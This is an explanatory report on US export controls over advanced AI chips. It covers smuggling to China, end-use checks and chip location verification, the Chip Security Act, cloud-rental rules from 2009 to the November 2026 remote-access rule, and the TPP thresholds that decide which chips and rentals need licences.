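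This evidence makes large-scale smuggling very likely, but its size remains uncertain by a factor of five. According to Quartz, Jensen Huang used to say that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track. He has since told Congress that some of Nvidia's chips ended up in China, as Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports.

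### Inspections and serial numbers

The oldest tracing tool is the end-use check, in which American officials visit a buyer to see whether the goods are at the location listed in the export papers. Officials need the host country's cooperation. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told reporters "We do not enforce America's export controls", but according to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026) he added that Singapore does facilitate American checks. Refusing or delaying a check carries a separate penalty. In a 2024 announcement of additions to the Entity List, a BIS official warned that foreign companies that evaded checks would "face consequences".

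Washington has also asked host governments to do more to track chips. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said that the United States wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Monitoring a shipment until it reaches the data centre does not show what happens to the chips after officials leave.

Sellers make visits too. When a Chinese appliance company ordered $120 million worth of servers through a broker who called himself William, the size of the order triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia's staff to check that the customer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips in that order among those smuggled into China.

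A serial-number audit is stricter because the auditor checks each machine against the seller's records. Megaspeed's census could clear the company if the law firm finds all 136,000 chips, or finds documents that account for the missing ones. But the firm works for Megaspeed, and someone could move the labels. In a better audit, the auditors would arrive unannounced and read each chip's identity electronically from inside the running server.

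### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help to prove its own location. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Since signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

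greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark in Singapore tests a chip in Johor, 30 kilometres away, and receives a reply after 2 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 200,000 × 0.002 ÷ 2 = 200 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even if someone cheated by using a radio link, which carries signals at nearly 300,000 kilometres a second, the limit would rise only to 300 kilometres.

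The journey itself takes 0.3 milliseconds. Network equipment and the chip's calculation take the other 1.7 milliseconds, which account for 170 of the 200 kilometres. A faster route or a nearer landmark would improve the precision, but better clocks would hardly help. The current precision is ample for Johor. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China.

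A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive faster than the signal can travel, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near. Because a busy network can also slow the reply, testers can repeat the measurement and keep the shortest time.

Because the chip signs its replies with a secret key, a computer in Johor can't answer on its own for a chip in Shenzhen. It would have to forward the request to Shenzhen and wait for the signed reply, and the delay would show that the chip is farther away than claimed. The method fails if someone extracts the key. It also can't find a chip that is switched off or disconnected, though officials would have a reason to visit if a chip stopped responding. It doesn't detect remote users either, so a cloud provider still has to check who its customers are.

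### The Chip Security Act and the objections to tracking

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips and can estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. An honest cloud company could use the software to prove that its chips are where they should be, but a smuggler would not install it.

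The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of tracing. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable detection of diversion "to the maximum extent practicable".

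The bill would let Commerce choose among mechanisms that include location signals, periodic audits and, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), statements by the companies themselves. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that companies can prepare for periodic audits by moving incriminating equipment, and wants random inspections like those at nuclear sites. The Supermicro allegations support this objection. If Commerce required only scheduled audits, the dummy servers and swapped labels would be as useful to a smuggler as before.

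The chip industry disputes that compulsory tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account. Foster's account is believable because the basic timing method is simple, although running it reliably on millions of chips would be harder than demonstrating it on a few.

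A more serious objection to location checks is that they could weaken security. Nvidia argued in 2025 against building back doors or remote "kill switches" into its chips, because hackers could exploit them. A location check only requires the chip to sign a number, and nobody has to be able to read its data or turn it off. Even so, software that accepts outside messages may contain bugs, and one bug could expose many data centres at once. A narrow design with published code would reduce this danger.

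Customers also have to trust whoever runs the system. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, and Nvidia denied that there were any. Foreign buyers might prefer a chip whose maker does not record where it is. The US government, by contrast, worries that Nvidia would have a conflict of interest if it ran the landmarks, because it would be checking its own customers. An independent operator would remove that conflict but would still have to convince foreign buyers that it was not collecting intelligence.

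Congressional leaders moved the act and two other chip bills towards the annual defence bill in July 2026, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Megaspeed scandal gave the bills new momentum. The last committee chairman whose approval the bills needed agreed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

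The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. Techkoll lists the Chip Security Act among the bill's contents. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote within days, but the bill was not law as of 9 December. If the final version keeps the one-year deadline, Commerce could wait until the end of 2027 to require any tracing, and the system would not cover the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already brought into China.

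## How export law treated rented computing until November 2026

American export law applies when goods, software or technical knowledge move. From 2009, BIS took the view that renting computing power involved no such movement, even when a Chinese company rented Nvidia chips in Johor. BIS kept that view as it tightened limits on the chips themselves, so a Chinese company could rent chips from an operator in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy.

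### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export mainly as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country also counts, and lawyers call this a deemed export. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the compiled form in which a program runs. Other provisions cover shipments between two foreign countries (reexports) and changes of end user or end use within one country (in-country transfers).

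Physical possession matters a great deal in export law. One commenter argued that sending a machine out for repair should not count as an in-country transfer. BIS disagreed, replying in the Federal Register in 2023 that the repairer receives the item and uses it for a new purpose. Handing a machine to another company for storage also counts, but repairing it on the owner's premises does not if the owner keeps possession and control. Moving a restricted server to another company's warehouse, even briefly, could therefore require a licence, although a tenant could use the same server over a network for years without one.

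The law could have worked differently. Under the same definition, a person in the United States who transfers control of certain spacecraft to a foreigner has made an export, even if the spacecraft stays in its orbit, but the definition had no such clause for computers.

### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

In October 2008 someone asked the Bureau of Industry and Security whether export rules applied to companies that sold computing over the internet. The bureau answered that the regulations did not cover the service itself, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). Sending controlled software or unpublished technical manuals to the customer would still be an export.

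BIS also considered who exports the results when a foreign user downloads data from the cloud. The provider is not the exporter, because the user gets the main benefit. But the user is not the exporter either, because the regulations require an exporter to be in the United States. This gap was important for AI because a training run produces the model's weights.

The opinion had an exception for weapons. Americans needed a licence for any service they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowing included being aware that this was highly probable. But providers had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality, and the enquirer had told BIS that providers couldn't see what customers were running, so a provider that asked nothing was unlikely to learn enough to need a licence.

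An existing licence exception for exported computers did restrict remote use, by barring nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the machines even over a network. BIS decided that this ban did not apply to a cloud that spread work over many machines, because nobody could tell which one a user was on. That reasoning fits the clouds of 2009 better than a lease of 500 identified racks to ByteDance. But this difference would not have helped much against ByteDance, because the ban did not cover Chinese nationals and BIS's main answer depended only on the absence of a shipment.

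The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the same reasoning to software. A foreign user who runs a program on an American server sends data and gets processed data back, so the program has not left the country. BIS concluded that foreign government users needed no licence to run certain encryption software on such a server, even though downloading it could require one. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that such a user works with the software exactly as if it were on a local hard drive.

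DeButts (2014) counts the 2014 letter as the third in a series on cloud services. Each letter answered one enquirer, and the 2009 letter warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. In practice, the position held for almost 18 years, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### Chip limits and the chips designed to fit them

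The modern chip controls began in late August 2022, when the US government sent letters telling Nvidia and AMD that some of their chips now needed a licence for China, and a general rule followed on 7 October, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*. The rule restricted a chip only if it met both of two thresholds. Norton Rose Fulbright's *New export controls on semiconductor and advanced computing related items to China* gives these as a transfer rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second and a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated much as total processing performance (TPP) is now.

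A chip designer could avoid the controls by staying under either limit, and slowing the links was the easier choice. Nvidia's A100 transferred 600 gigabytes a second. Its Chinese version, the A800, transferred 400, according to a distributor's specifications reported by The Express Tribune. For most AI work, the two chips were otherwise the same. Nvidia had the A800 in production before the October rule came out. The H800 was a similar version of the H100. Slower links make large training runs less efficient, but engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that less data moves between chips.

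BIS closed this route in October 2023 by dropping the link speed from the test. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was 4,800 or more, whatever its links. It also needed one if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density at least 5.92, where

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

The density test stops a company from buying many small chips in place of a few large ones. An H100 has a TPP of 15,831 and an area of 814 square millimetres, which makes its density 19.4. If a designer cut it into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the main threshold, but the same density of 19.4, so each would still need a licence.

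Exporters had to notify BIS before selling chips in a lower band to China and wait 25 days for possible objections. The band covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside both groups. It had 15% of the H100's speed and the same area, which gave it a TPP of about 2,370, below the first group's minimum, and a density of about 2.9, below the second group's minimum.

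| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule | Licence for China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | no | yes |
| H100 | 15,831 | 900 | yes | yes |
| H800 | 15,831 | 400 | no | yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | not yet on sale | no, until April 2025 |

The A800 and H800 were legal for about a year. BIS had planned to apply the new limits to them from 17 November 2023, but told Nvidia on 23 October that the limits applied immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). The H20 stayed legal longer because the 2023 test did not measure memory bandwidth. Nvidia could therefore sell China a chip with little arithmetic power that was still very good at inference.

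### Owning chips abroad and renting them

The 2022 rule also restricted parts for supercomputers in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflop/s at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). About 1,500 H100s together reach the 64-bit threshold. A commenter warned BIS that Chinese users could send supercomputing work to computers in other countries, possibly including the United States, and asked whether the 2009 opinion still applied. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do.

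In 2023, the United States extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to dozens more countries, including the Gulf states, because of the risk that they would pass chips on to China. The new rule also covered companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever they operated. Alibaba therefore needed a licence to put H100s in its own data centre in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to Alibaba without one.

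Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) noted that the rule placed no restrictions on cloud providers. BIS instead asked for comments on the subject, including how a provider might recognise that a customer was training a powerful model. SIIA, a software trade association, replied that new duties could duplicate existing ones and harm American providers' standing abroad. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring providers to identify their foreign customers, which would not by itself require them to refuse any.

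Tan points out that existing law allowed BIS to attach conditions on remote use to its chip licences. That power was of little use in Malaysia, where most buyers did not need a licence. It was of no use for data centres in the United States, because a sale to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to apply export controls worldwide. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It set new licence requirements for advanced chips and, for the first time, for the weights of some AI models. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) explains how the framework would have worked.

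The rule divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies were in the top tier, and companies based there could receive chips in any of those countries fairly freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the bottom tier, where exports remained effectively banned. All other countries, from Singapore to Yemen, were in the middle tier. A company's tier depended on its ultimate parent, so Volvo, a Swedish carmaker with a Chinese majority owner, would have counted as Chinese.

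Chips could enter a middle-tier country in four main ways. Two required the buyer to be a validated end user, a company that BIS had approved in advance.

| Route | Limit | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 1,699 H100e per customer per year | notice to BIS, no licence |
| Country quota | 49,901 H100e in total for 2025–2027 | double the quota if the government signs an agreement with Washington |
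| National validated end user | about 320,000 H100e in one country, phased in | security rules and a list of current customers |
| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's compute in any one middle-tier country | 75% of its compute in the top tier, and half in the US if it is American |

The rule measured these quotas in TPP, so each new generation of chips used them up faster. Patel and his co-authors calculate that about 13,000 GB300 chips, an investment of around a billion dollars, would have filled a country's ordinary three-year quota. Aolani plans to rent ByteDance a cluster of roughly 90,000 H100e, nearly twice that quota.

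The control on weights applied to closed models, those whose developers do not publish the weights, if training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold would rise if someone published the weights of a larger model, since there is little point in restricting a model weaker than one anybody can download. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, 90,000 H100e could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month:

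10²⁶ ÷ (90,000 × 989.4 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 2.8 million seconds, or 32 days

The rule's quotas would have limited how many chips an independent operator in Malaysia could acquire, whoever its customers were. The rule would also have restricted companies from outside the top tier in training models above the threshold. Patel and colleagues wrote that, to comply, clouds would have had to track what customers did on clusters of 10,000 chips or more, which would have made customer confidentiality, and hardware that hides a customer's data from the operator, "effectively illegal". Smaller rentals for inference or for adapting existing models would have continued.

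Patel and his co-authors accused Microsoft, Amazon and Google of regulatory capture. These companies already had most of their chips in the United States and could easily have met the percentage limits, while a neocloud based in India or the Gulf would have needed its own approval and been confined to one country at a time. The analysts also saw a loophole in the small-order exemption, which would have let ten shell companies together buy almost 17,000 H100e a year without a licence. But they doubted that the rule would greatly reduce total chip shipments, because much of the construction would have moved to top-tier countries or to the large American companies.

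Allies objected to the ranking. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, and Poland, a NATO ally, was not among them. The European Commission publicly expressed concern. The split was also awkward for the EU's single market, in which companies expect to move equipment freely between member states.

Companies had 120 days to comply with the rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, but BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026, according to Wiley. By October 2026 the DayOne campus in Johor alone had 584,000 H100e, almost 12 times the ordinary quota for all of Malaysia. Some of those chips might have been allowed, since purchases by validated end users did not count towards the quota. However, an unknown operator with Chinese customers would have had trouble getting that status.

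### H200 licences for China

The Trump administration then relaxed the controls on sales to China itself. BIS had reviewed applications to send advanced chips there under a presumption of denial until January 2026, when a new policy (Federal Register, 2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20, which the US government had restricted nine months earlier.

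Several conditions protected American buyers. The exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. Total exports of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers had received, measured in TPP. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to customers in the United States, for example, it could have sent up to 500,000 to China. An independent American laboratory also had to test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips were no faster than the application stated.

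Other conditions dealt with remote use, in far more detail than BIS had ever required of a foreign data centre in Malaysia:

- The buyer had to screen its cloud customers and keep out military users and organisations on the Entity List.
- The exporter had to give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places, or with parent companies there.
- A cloud provider could not pass weights trained on the chips to users missing from the application unless BIS agreed.
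- Military and other barred users could not get remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

A Chinese cloud company would therefore have had to name its ordinary domestic customers to the US government before it received the chips. The laboratory tests could show what an H200 was capable of, but not who used it after it arrived. BIS would have had to verify the users inside China, where it has little power to conduct inspections.

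The relaxed policy applied only to shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. Applications to supply Chinese companies' data centres in other countries still faced a presumption of denial. Alibaba could therefore apply for H200s in Hangzhou with some hope of success, but an application for the same chips at its own site in Malaysia would probably fail. It could also rent faster Blackwell chips from a Malaysian operator without applying.

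Even with American permission, H200 sales to China depended on Beijing, whose response Tan described in May 2026 as "lukewarm". The Chinese government was pressing technology companies to use domestic chips and was reportedly considering its own limits on chip imports. It is unclear how many H200s had reached China by late 2026. The 50% cap gives only an upper limit, and BIS's forecast of 100 additional licence applications a year counted applications rather than chips and was made before Chinese buyers had responded.

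### Arguments for and against leaving rental open

Critics argue that blocking the sale of chips while allowing their rental makes little sense if the aim is to slow Chinese AI, because a chip in Johor can train the same model as a chip in Shenzhen. Mike Lawler, the congressman behind the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS control remote use, calls cloud rental the "weakest link" in the system. Tan reports that at least 11 organisations linked to the Chinese state had sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries. Some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, need chips to be physically present, but a remote cluster is enough for training models or analysing intelligence.

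CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, a response to the 2023 rule from a Georgetown University research centre, advised against restricting rentals by American providers. CSET thought few Chinese companies would want to rent while China's own chips remained reasonably close to the best foreign ones. It also expected a ban to push customers towards foreign suppliers, speed up China's push for self-sufficiency and deprive the United States of its view of Chinese AI development. The first reason now looks weak, because by 2026 Chinese companies were renting roughly a million H100e abroad and the gap in chip performance had widened.

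Rentals bring money to American chipmakers and cloud companies, and Nvidia argues that they keep foreign developers tied to American technology. But chipmakers have been selling nearly everything they can produce, so they would have had other buyers for many of the chips that serve Chinese tenants. Losing those tenants would do more harm to operators that have already built data centres for them. Supporters of controls also argue that cheap access to American chips helps Chinese developers compete with American ones for customers.

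Visibility is an advantage when the provider is American and within reach of US surveillance law. But Chinese customers seem to prefer renting in third countries for this reason, so the United States had the least visibility in the places where they rented most. CSET's point about visibility is stronger for American providers, the only ones it considered.

The risk that China would retaliate against a ban on renting is harder to dismiss. In 2025 the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries majority-owned by listed Chinese companies. China responded to this and to American tariffs with broad restrictions on rare earth exports, and both sides then suspended their measures for a year. A ban on renting could bring similar restrictions back, and China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need. Host countries would also resent American rules about whom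 their own companies may serve, and some might turn to Chinese chips, although China currently has few to export.

Opponents of controls also wanted to keep a ban in reserve as leverage, because the United States could cut off access only once and might need the threat more if Chinese AI became more dangerous. Supporters replied that open rental weakened the leverage Washington already had, since a company that could rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia had less reason to make concessions for an H200 in China.

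The value of waiting depends on what a later cutoff could still stop. A cutoff would interrupt training under way and make the next model harder to build, but any weights that customers have already downloaded would stay in China. Waiting also made a ban harder to impose, because each new long lease gave host governments, lenders and American investors another reason to oppose it.

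## The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 19 November 2026, the United States began to require a licence for chips in foreign data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), as an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule is 132 pages long and that BIS used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual consultation.

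The new requirement is an end-use control on the chips and does not redefine renting as an export. Anyone who ships the chips to a foreign data centre, or changes their user or use within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide significant computing power to a Chinese company. BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014, which left cloud services outside export law, survive in a narrower form, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

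### Which chips and which customers

The control covers the AI chips that BIS already restricted, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It applies to such chips even when they are made in Taiwan, because BIS kept an older provision that extends American export law to foreign products made with American technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately, according to Morrison Foerster.

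American export law normally does not cover a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, usually up to a quarter. The new control has no such minimum. A server assembled in Malaysia around American chips needs a licence even if most of its value comes from elsewhere, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement by buying such a server from a foreign maker.

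The rule covers a customer if its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, are in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including Iran and North Korea, and export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. Apex, the Singapore company that paid Megaspeed in advance for computing, counts as Chinese because Alibaba owns it.

Minority stakes are harder to judge. DayOne, which runs the Johor campus with 584,000 H100e, began as the international arm of GDS, a large Chinese data-centre developer. Asia Times reports that GDS still holds 25%, which would not ordinarily make it DayOne's ultimate parent. But BIS requires chip exporters and data centres to look for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control of their customers, so DayOne's suppliers would at least have to examine the stake.

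The rule also covers indirect access. If a Malaysian data centre leases machines to a reseller in Singapore whose client is Tencent, the data centre is still supplying a Chinese company.

### What an exporter or operator must know

As in earlier export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a person deliberately avoids the facts. A seller who ships 500 racks to a small operator without asking who will use them would therefore have a poor defence.

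An exporter is judged on what it knew at the time of the transaction. Suppose it sells chips to an operator that honestly plans to serve Malaysian banks, and a year later the operator signs up ByteDance. The exporter has done nothing wrong, but the operator needs a licence because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia. An operator that bought the chips second-hand would also need a licence for that change, even if it had no part in the original export.

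BIS will review applications for remote access case by case. Under its policy of January 2026, applications to supply a Chinese company's own data centre outside China faced a presumption of denial. On paper, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting permission to rent chips in Malaysia than to install them there itself. It is unclear how many licences BIS intends to grant.

### The threshold in chips

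Computing power counts as significant when it exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of 15,831, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 758 H100s

A data centre could rent 94 eight-chip servers to Chinese customers and stay below the limit, but a 95th would take it over.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. The B200 performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,250 × 16 = 36,000. A rack of 72 has a total TPP of about 2.6 million, so the fifth rack takes the total over the limit. Epoch AI's slightly higher estimate, that a B200 equals 2.5 H100s, gives the same result.

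The GB300, a later Blackwell chip, is much faster at 4 bits, and TPP uses the precision that gives the highest value. Patel and his co-authors calculated that about 13,000 GB300s would have filled the diffusion framework's national quota of 790 million TPP, which implies about 60,000 TPP per chip. A rack of 72 would have about 4.3 million TPP, and three racks would exceed the limit.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit | Complete systems |
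|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,831 | 759 | 95 servers of 8 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 5 racks of 72 |
| GB300 | about 60,000 | about 200 | 3 racks of 72 |

At the price Indosat paid, 334 Blackwell chips would cost about $14 million. All four reported rentals with known chip counts are far larger:

| Customer and operator | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indosat | 2,304 Blackwell | 83 million | 7 |
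| Tencent, Nscale | 6,000 GB300 | 360 million | 30 |
| Tencent, Japanese provider | 15,000 B200 | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance, Aolani (planned) | 36,000 B200 | 1,296 million | 108 |

The first row assumes that INF Tech's chips are B200s. A more improvised rental would probably also have exceeded the limit. Asia Times recounts a 2025 Wall Street Journal report about four Chinese engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers. If each server held eight H100s, the servers totaled 38 million TPP, three times the limit.

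A developer can do useful work below the limit but cannot train a frontier model in any reasonable time. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Biden administration wanted to control a model's weights. Running a trained model takes far less computing power. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on two eight-chip H100 servers, so 94 servers could hold 47 copies.

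The choice of chip also affects how much performance a customer gets under the limit, since H200s are better at inference than H100s with the same TPP. GB300s are a poor choice for staying under the limit because 200 of them are only as fast as about 500 H100s at 16-bit precision. Operators that want to serve Chinese customers without a licence therefore have a reason to rent out older chips.

### Splitting a rental between sites

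BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings, but sites that are not linked count separately.

Splitting the four contracts in the table into rentals below the limit would take about 190 unlinked sites. That would be useless for a large training run, because sites working on the same run would be linked. Inference is easier to divide. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten independent operators and serve its users from all of them. But BIS might regard the ten sites as linked if the company moved users automatically between them.

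The rule is less clear on whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. BIS's summary of the rule refers to supplying "companies", but its fuller description of the control refers to "an entity". Ten unrelated start-ups renting 100 H100s each at one site would exceed the limit only if their rentals count together. The word "aggregate" doesn't settle this, because even a single customer's chips have to be added up. A cautious operator would add up the chips rented by all its Chinese customers, and Morrison Foerster recommends that companies raise the method of aggregation in their comments to BIS.

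### The exemption for recommendation systems

Commercial recommendation systems, which choose the posts or products that users see, do not need a licence. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to ByteDance, whose main business depends on recommending videos.

It is also difficult to enforce, because the same chips can be used to recommend videos and to train a language model. If ByteDance leased bare machines for TikTok and then used them to train a chatbot, the new use would require a licence, but the operator might never find out.

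### Services already running

Data centres that were already providing significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The licence must be issued by that date, so even an operator that applies promptly depends on how quickly BIS processes the application.

The penalty probably takes this form because BIS has little legal authority over an existing service. The chips arrived long ago, and if neither the customer nor the use has changed, there may be no new export or transfer to license. BIS can instead threaten to stop the operator from getting more chips. That threat would be serious for Aolani, which needs tens of thousands of them, but weaker for an operator content to run its current machines until they wear out.

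Ninety days is also long enough for a large training run. A cluster the size of the one planned for ByteDance could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed. ByteDance could then download the weights, because the November rule also removed the Biden administration's control on model weights.

Shipments that were on their way when the rule took effect have a separate grace period of 30 days, subject to conditions.

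### Licences for five countries

The rule also requires a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list. A Malaysian company that wants H100s to serve local hospitals therefore needs American approval.

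Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this country requirement if the exporter reports the transactions. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. Microsoft can therefore keep expanding in Johor while a Malaysian competitor, or the British company Nscale, waits for a licence. The exemption does not cover the control on remote access, so Oracle could import chips into Johor without a licence but would need one to supply them for a large ByteDance cluster.

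Foundries must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. In a related change, BIS has left chip designers in the countries that face a licence requirement with fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

### Data centres inside the United States

News reports disagreed about where the remote-access control applies. Stan wrote that it covers data centres "anywhere", while Johnson wrote that it covers data centres in countries under arms embargoes. Johnson confuses the location of the chips with that of the customer's headquarters. Stan's description is closer, since the Bureau of Industry and Security uses the phrase "wherever located", but it is probably too broad.

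The licence requirement applies only to an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, so it does not cover a sale of chips to an operator in Texas. BIS also refers to "overseas data centers" in its summary of the rule and to "third countries" in its press release. "Wherever located" therefore most likely means in any foreign country, including allies such as Japan and Britain.

On this reading, ByteDance can still rent Nvidia's best chips in Texas without a licence, and Tan expected some Chinese companies to do so. However, if an American cloud company links its sites in Texas and Johor, BIS could decide that the Texas capacity counts towards the limit when the company sends more chips to Johor.

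The table applies both licence requirements to newly supplied chips:

| Operator and customer | Licence because of the country | Licence because of remote access |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in Johor, serving European companies | no, with reports | no |
| Oracle in Johor, leasing 10,000 H100s to ByteDance | no, with reports | yes |
| Malaysian operator, serving local hospitals | yes | no |
| Malaysian operator, leasing 36,000 B200s to ByteDance | yes | yes |
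| Japanese operator, leasing 15,000 B200s to Tencent | no | yes |
| Japanese operator, leasing 500 H100s to a Shanghai start-up, its only Chinese customer | no | no |
| Texan operator, leasing 36,000 B200s to ByteDance | no | probably not |

### Access to finished models

A Chinese company can also use foreign chips without renting them, by paying for the output of a model that somebody else runs. It is uncertain whether this counts as access to computing power. BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and "direct or indirect access" is a broad phrase. But an API customer does not control any chips and shares them with many other users, so the operator has no obvious TPP to assign to that customer. One possible measure is the average number of chips processing the customer's requests, which would put the limit at a constant load of 758 H100s.

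The question matters most for open models. A Malaysian company could run a Chinese model on its own Blackwell chips and sell the output to a firm in Shanghai. If BIS does not count such sales, the Shanghai firm could get almost unlimited inference abroad, although it could not train its own model this way.

The rule is clearer in the reverse case. If Alibaba rents chips in Malaysia to serve customers in Indonesia, Alibaba is receiving the computing, so the operator needs a licence above the limit even though none of the users is in China.

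### The dispute over who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the agency's own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

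Days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had cited two people familiar with the process as saying that Commerce was completing the rule. The two accounts are compatible, since Commerce could have been finalising a text that others drafted or rewrote. BIS would have little reason to credit others with its own work, so the other two bodies probably did control the final version. BIS will decide on licences under a text that it attributes to others, so operators will find it harder to predict how it will read the unclear parts.

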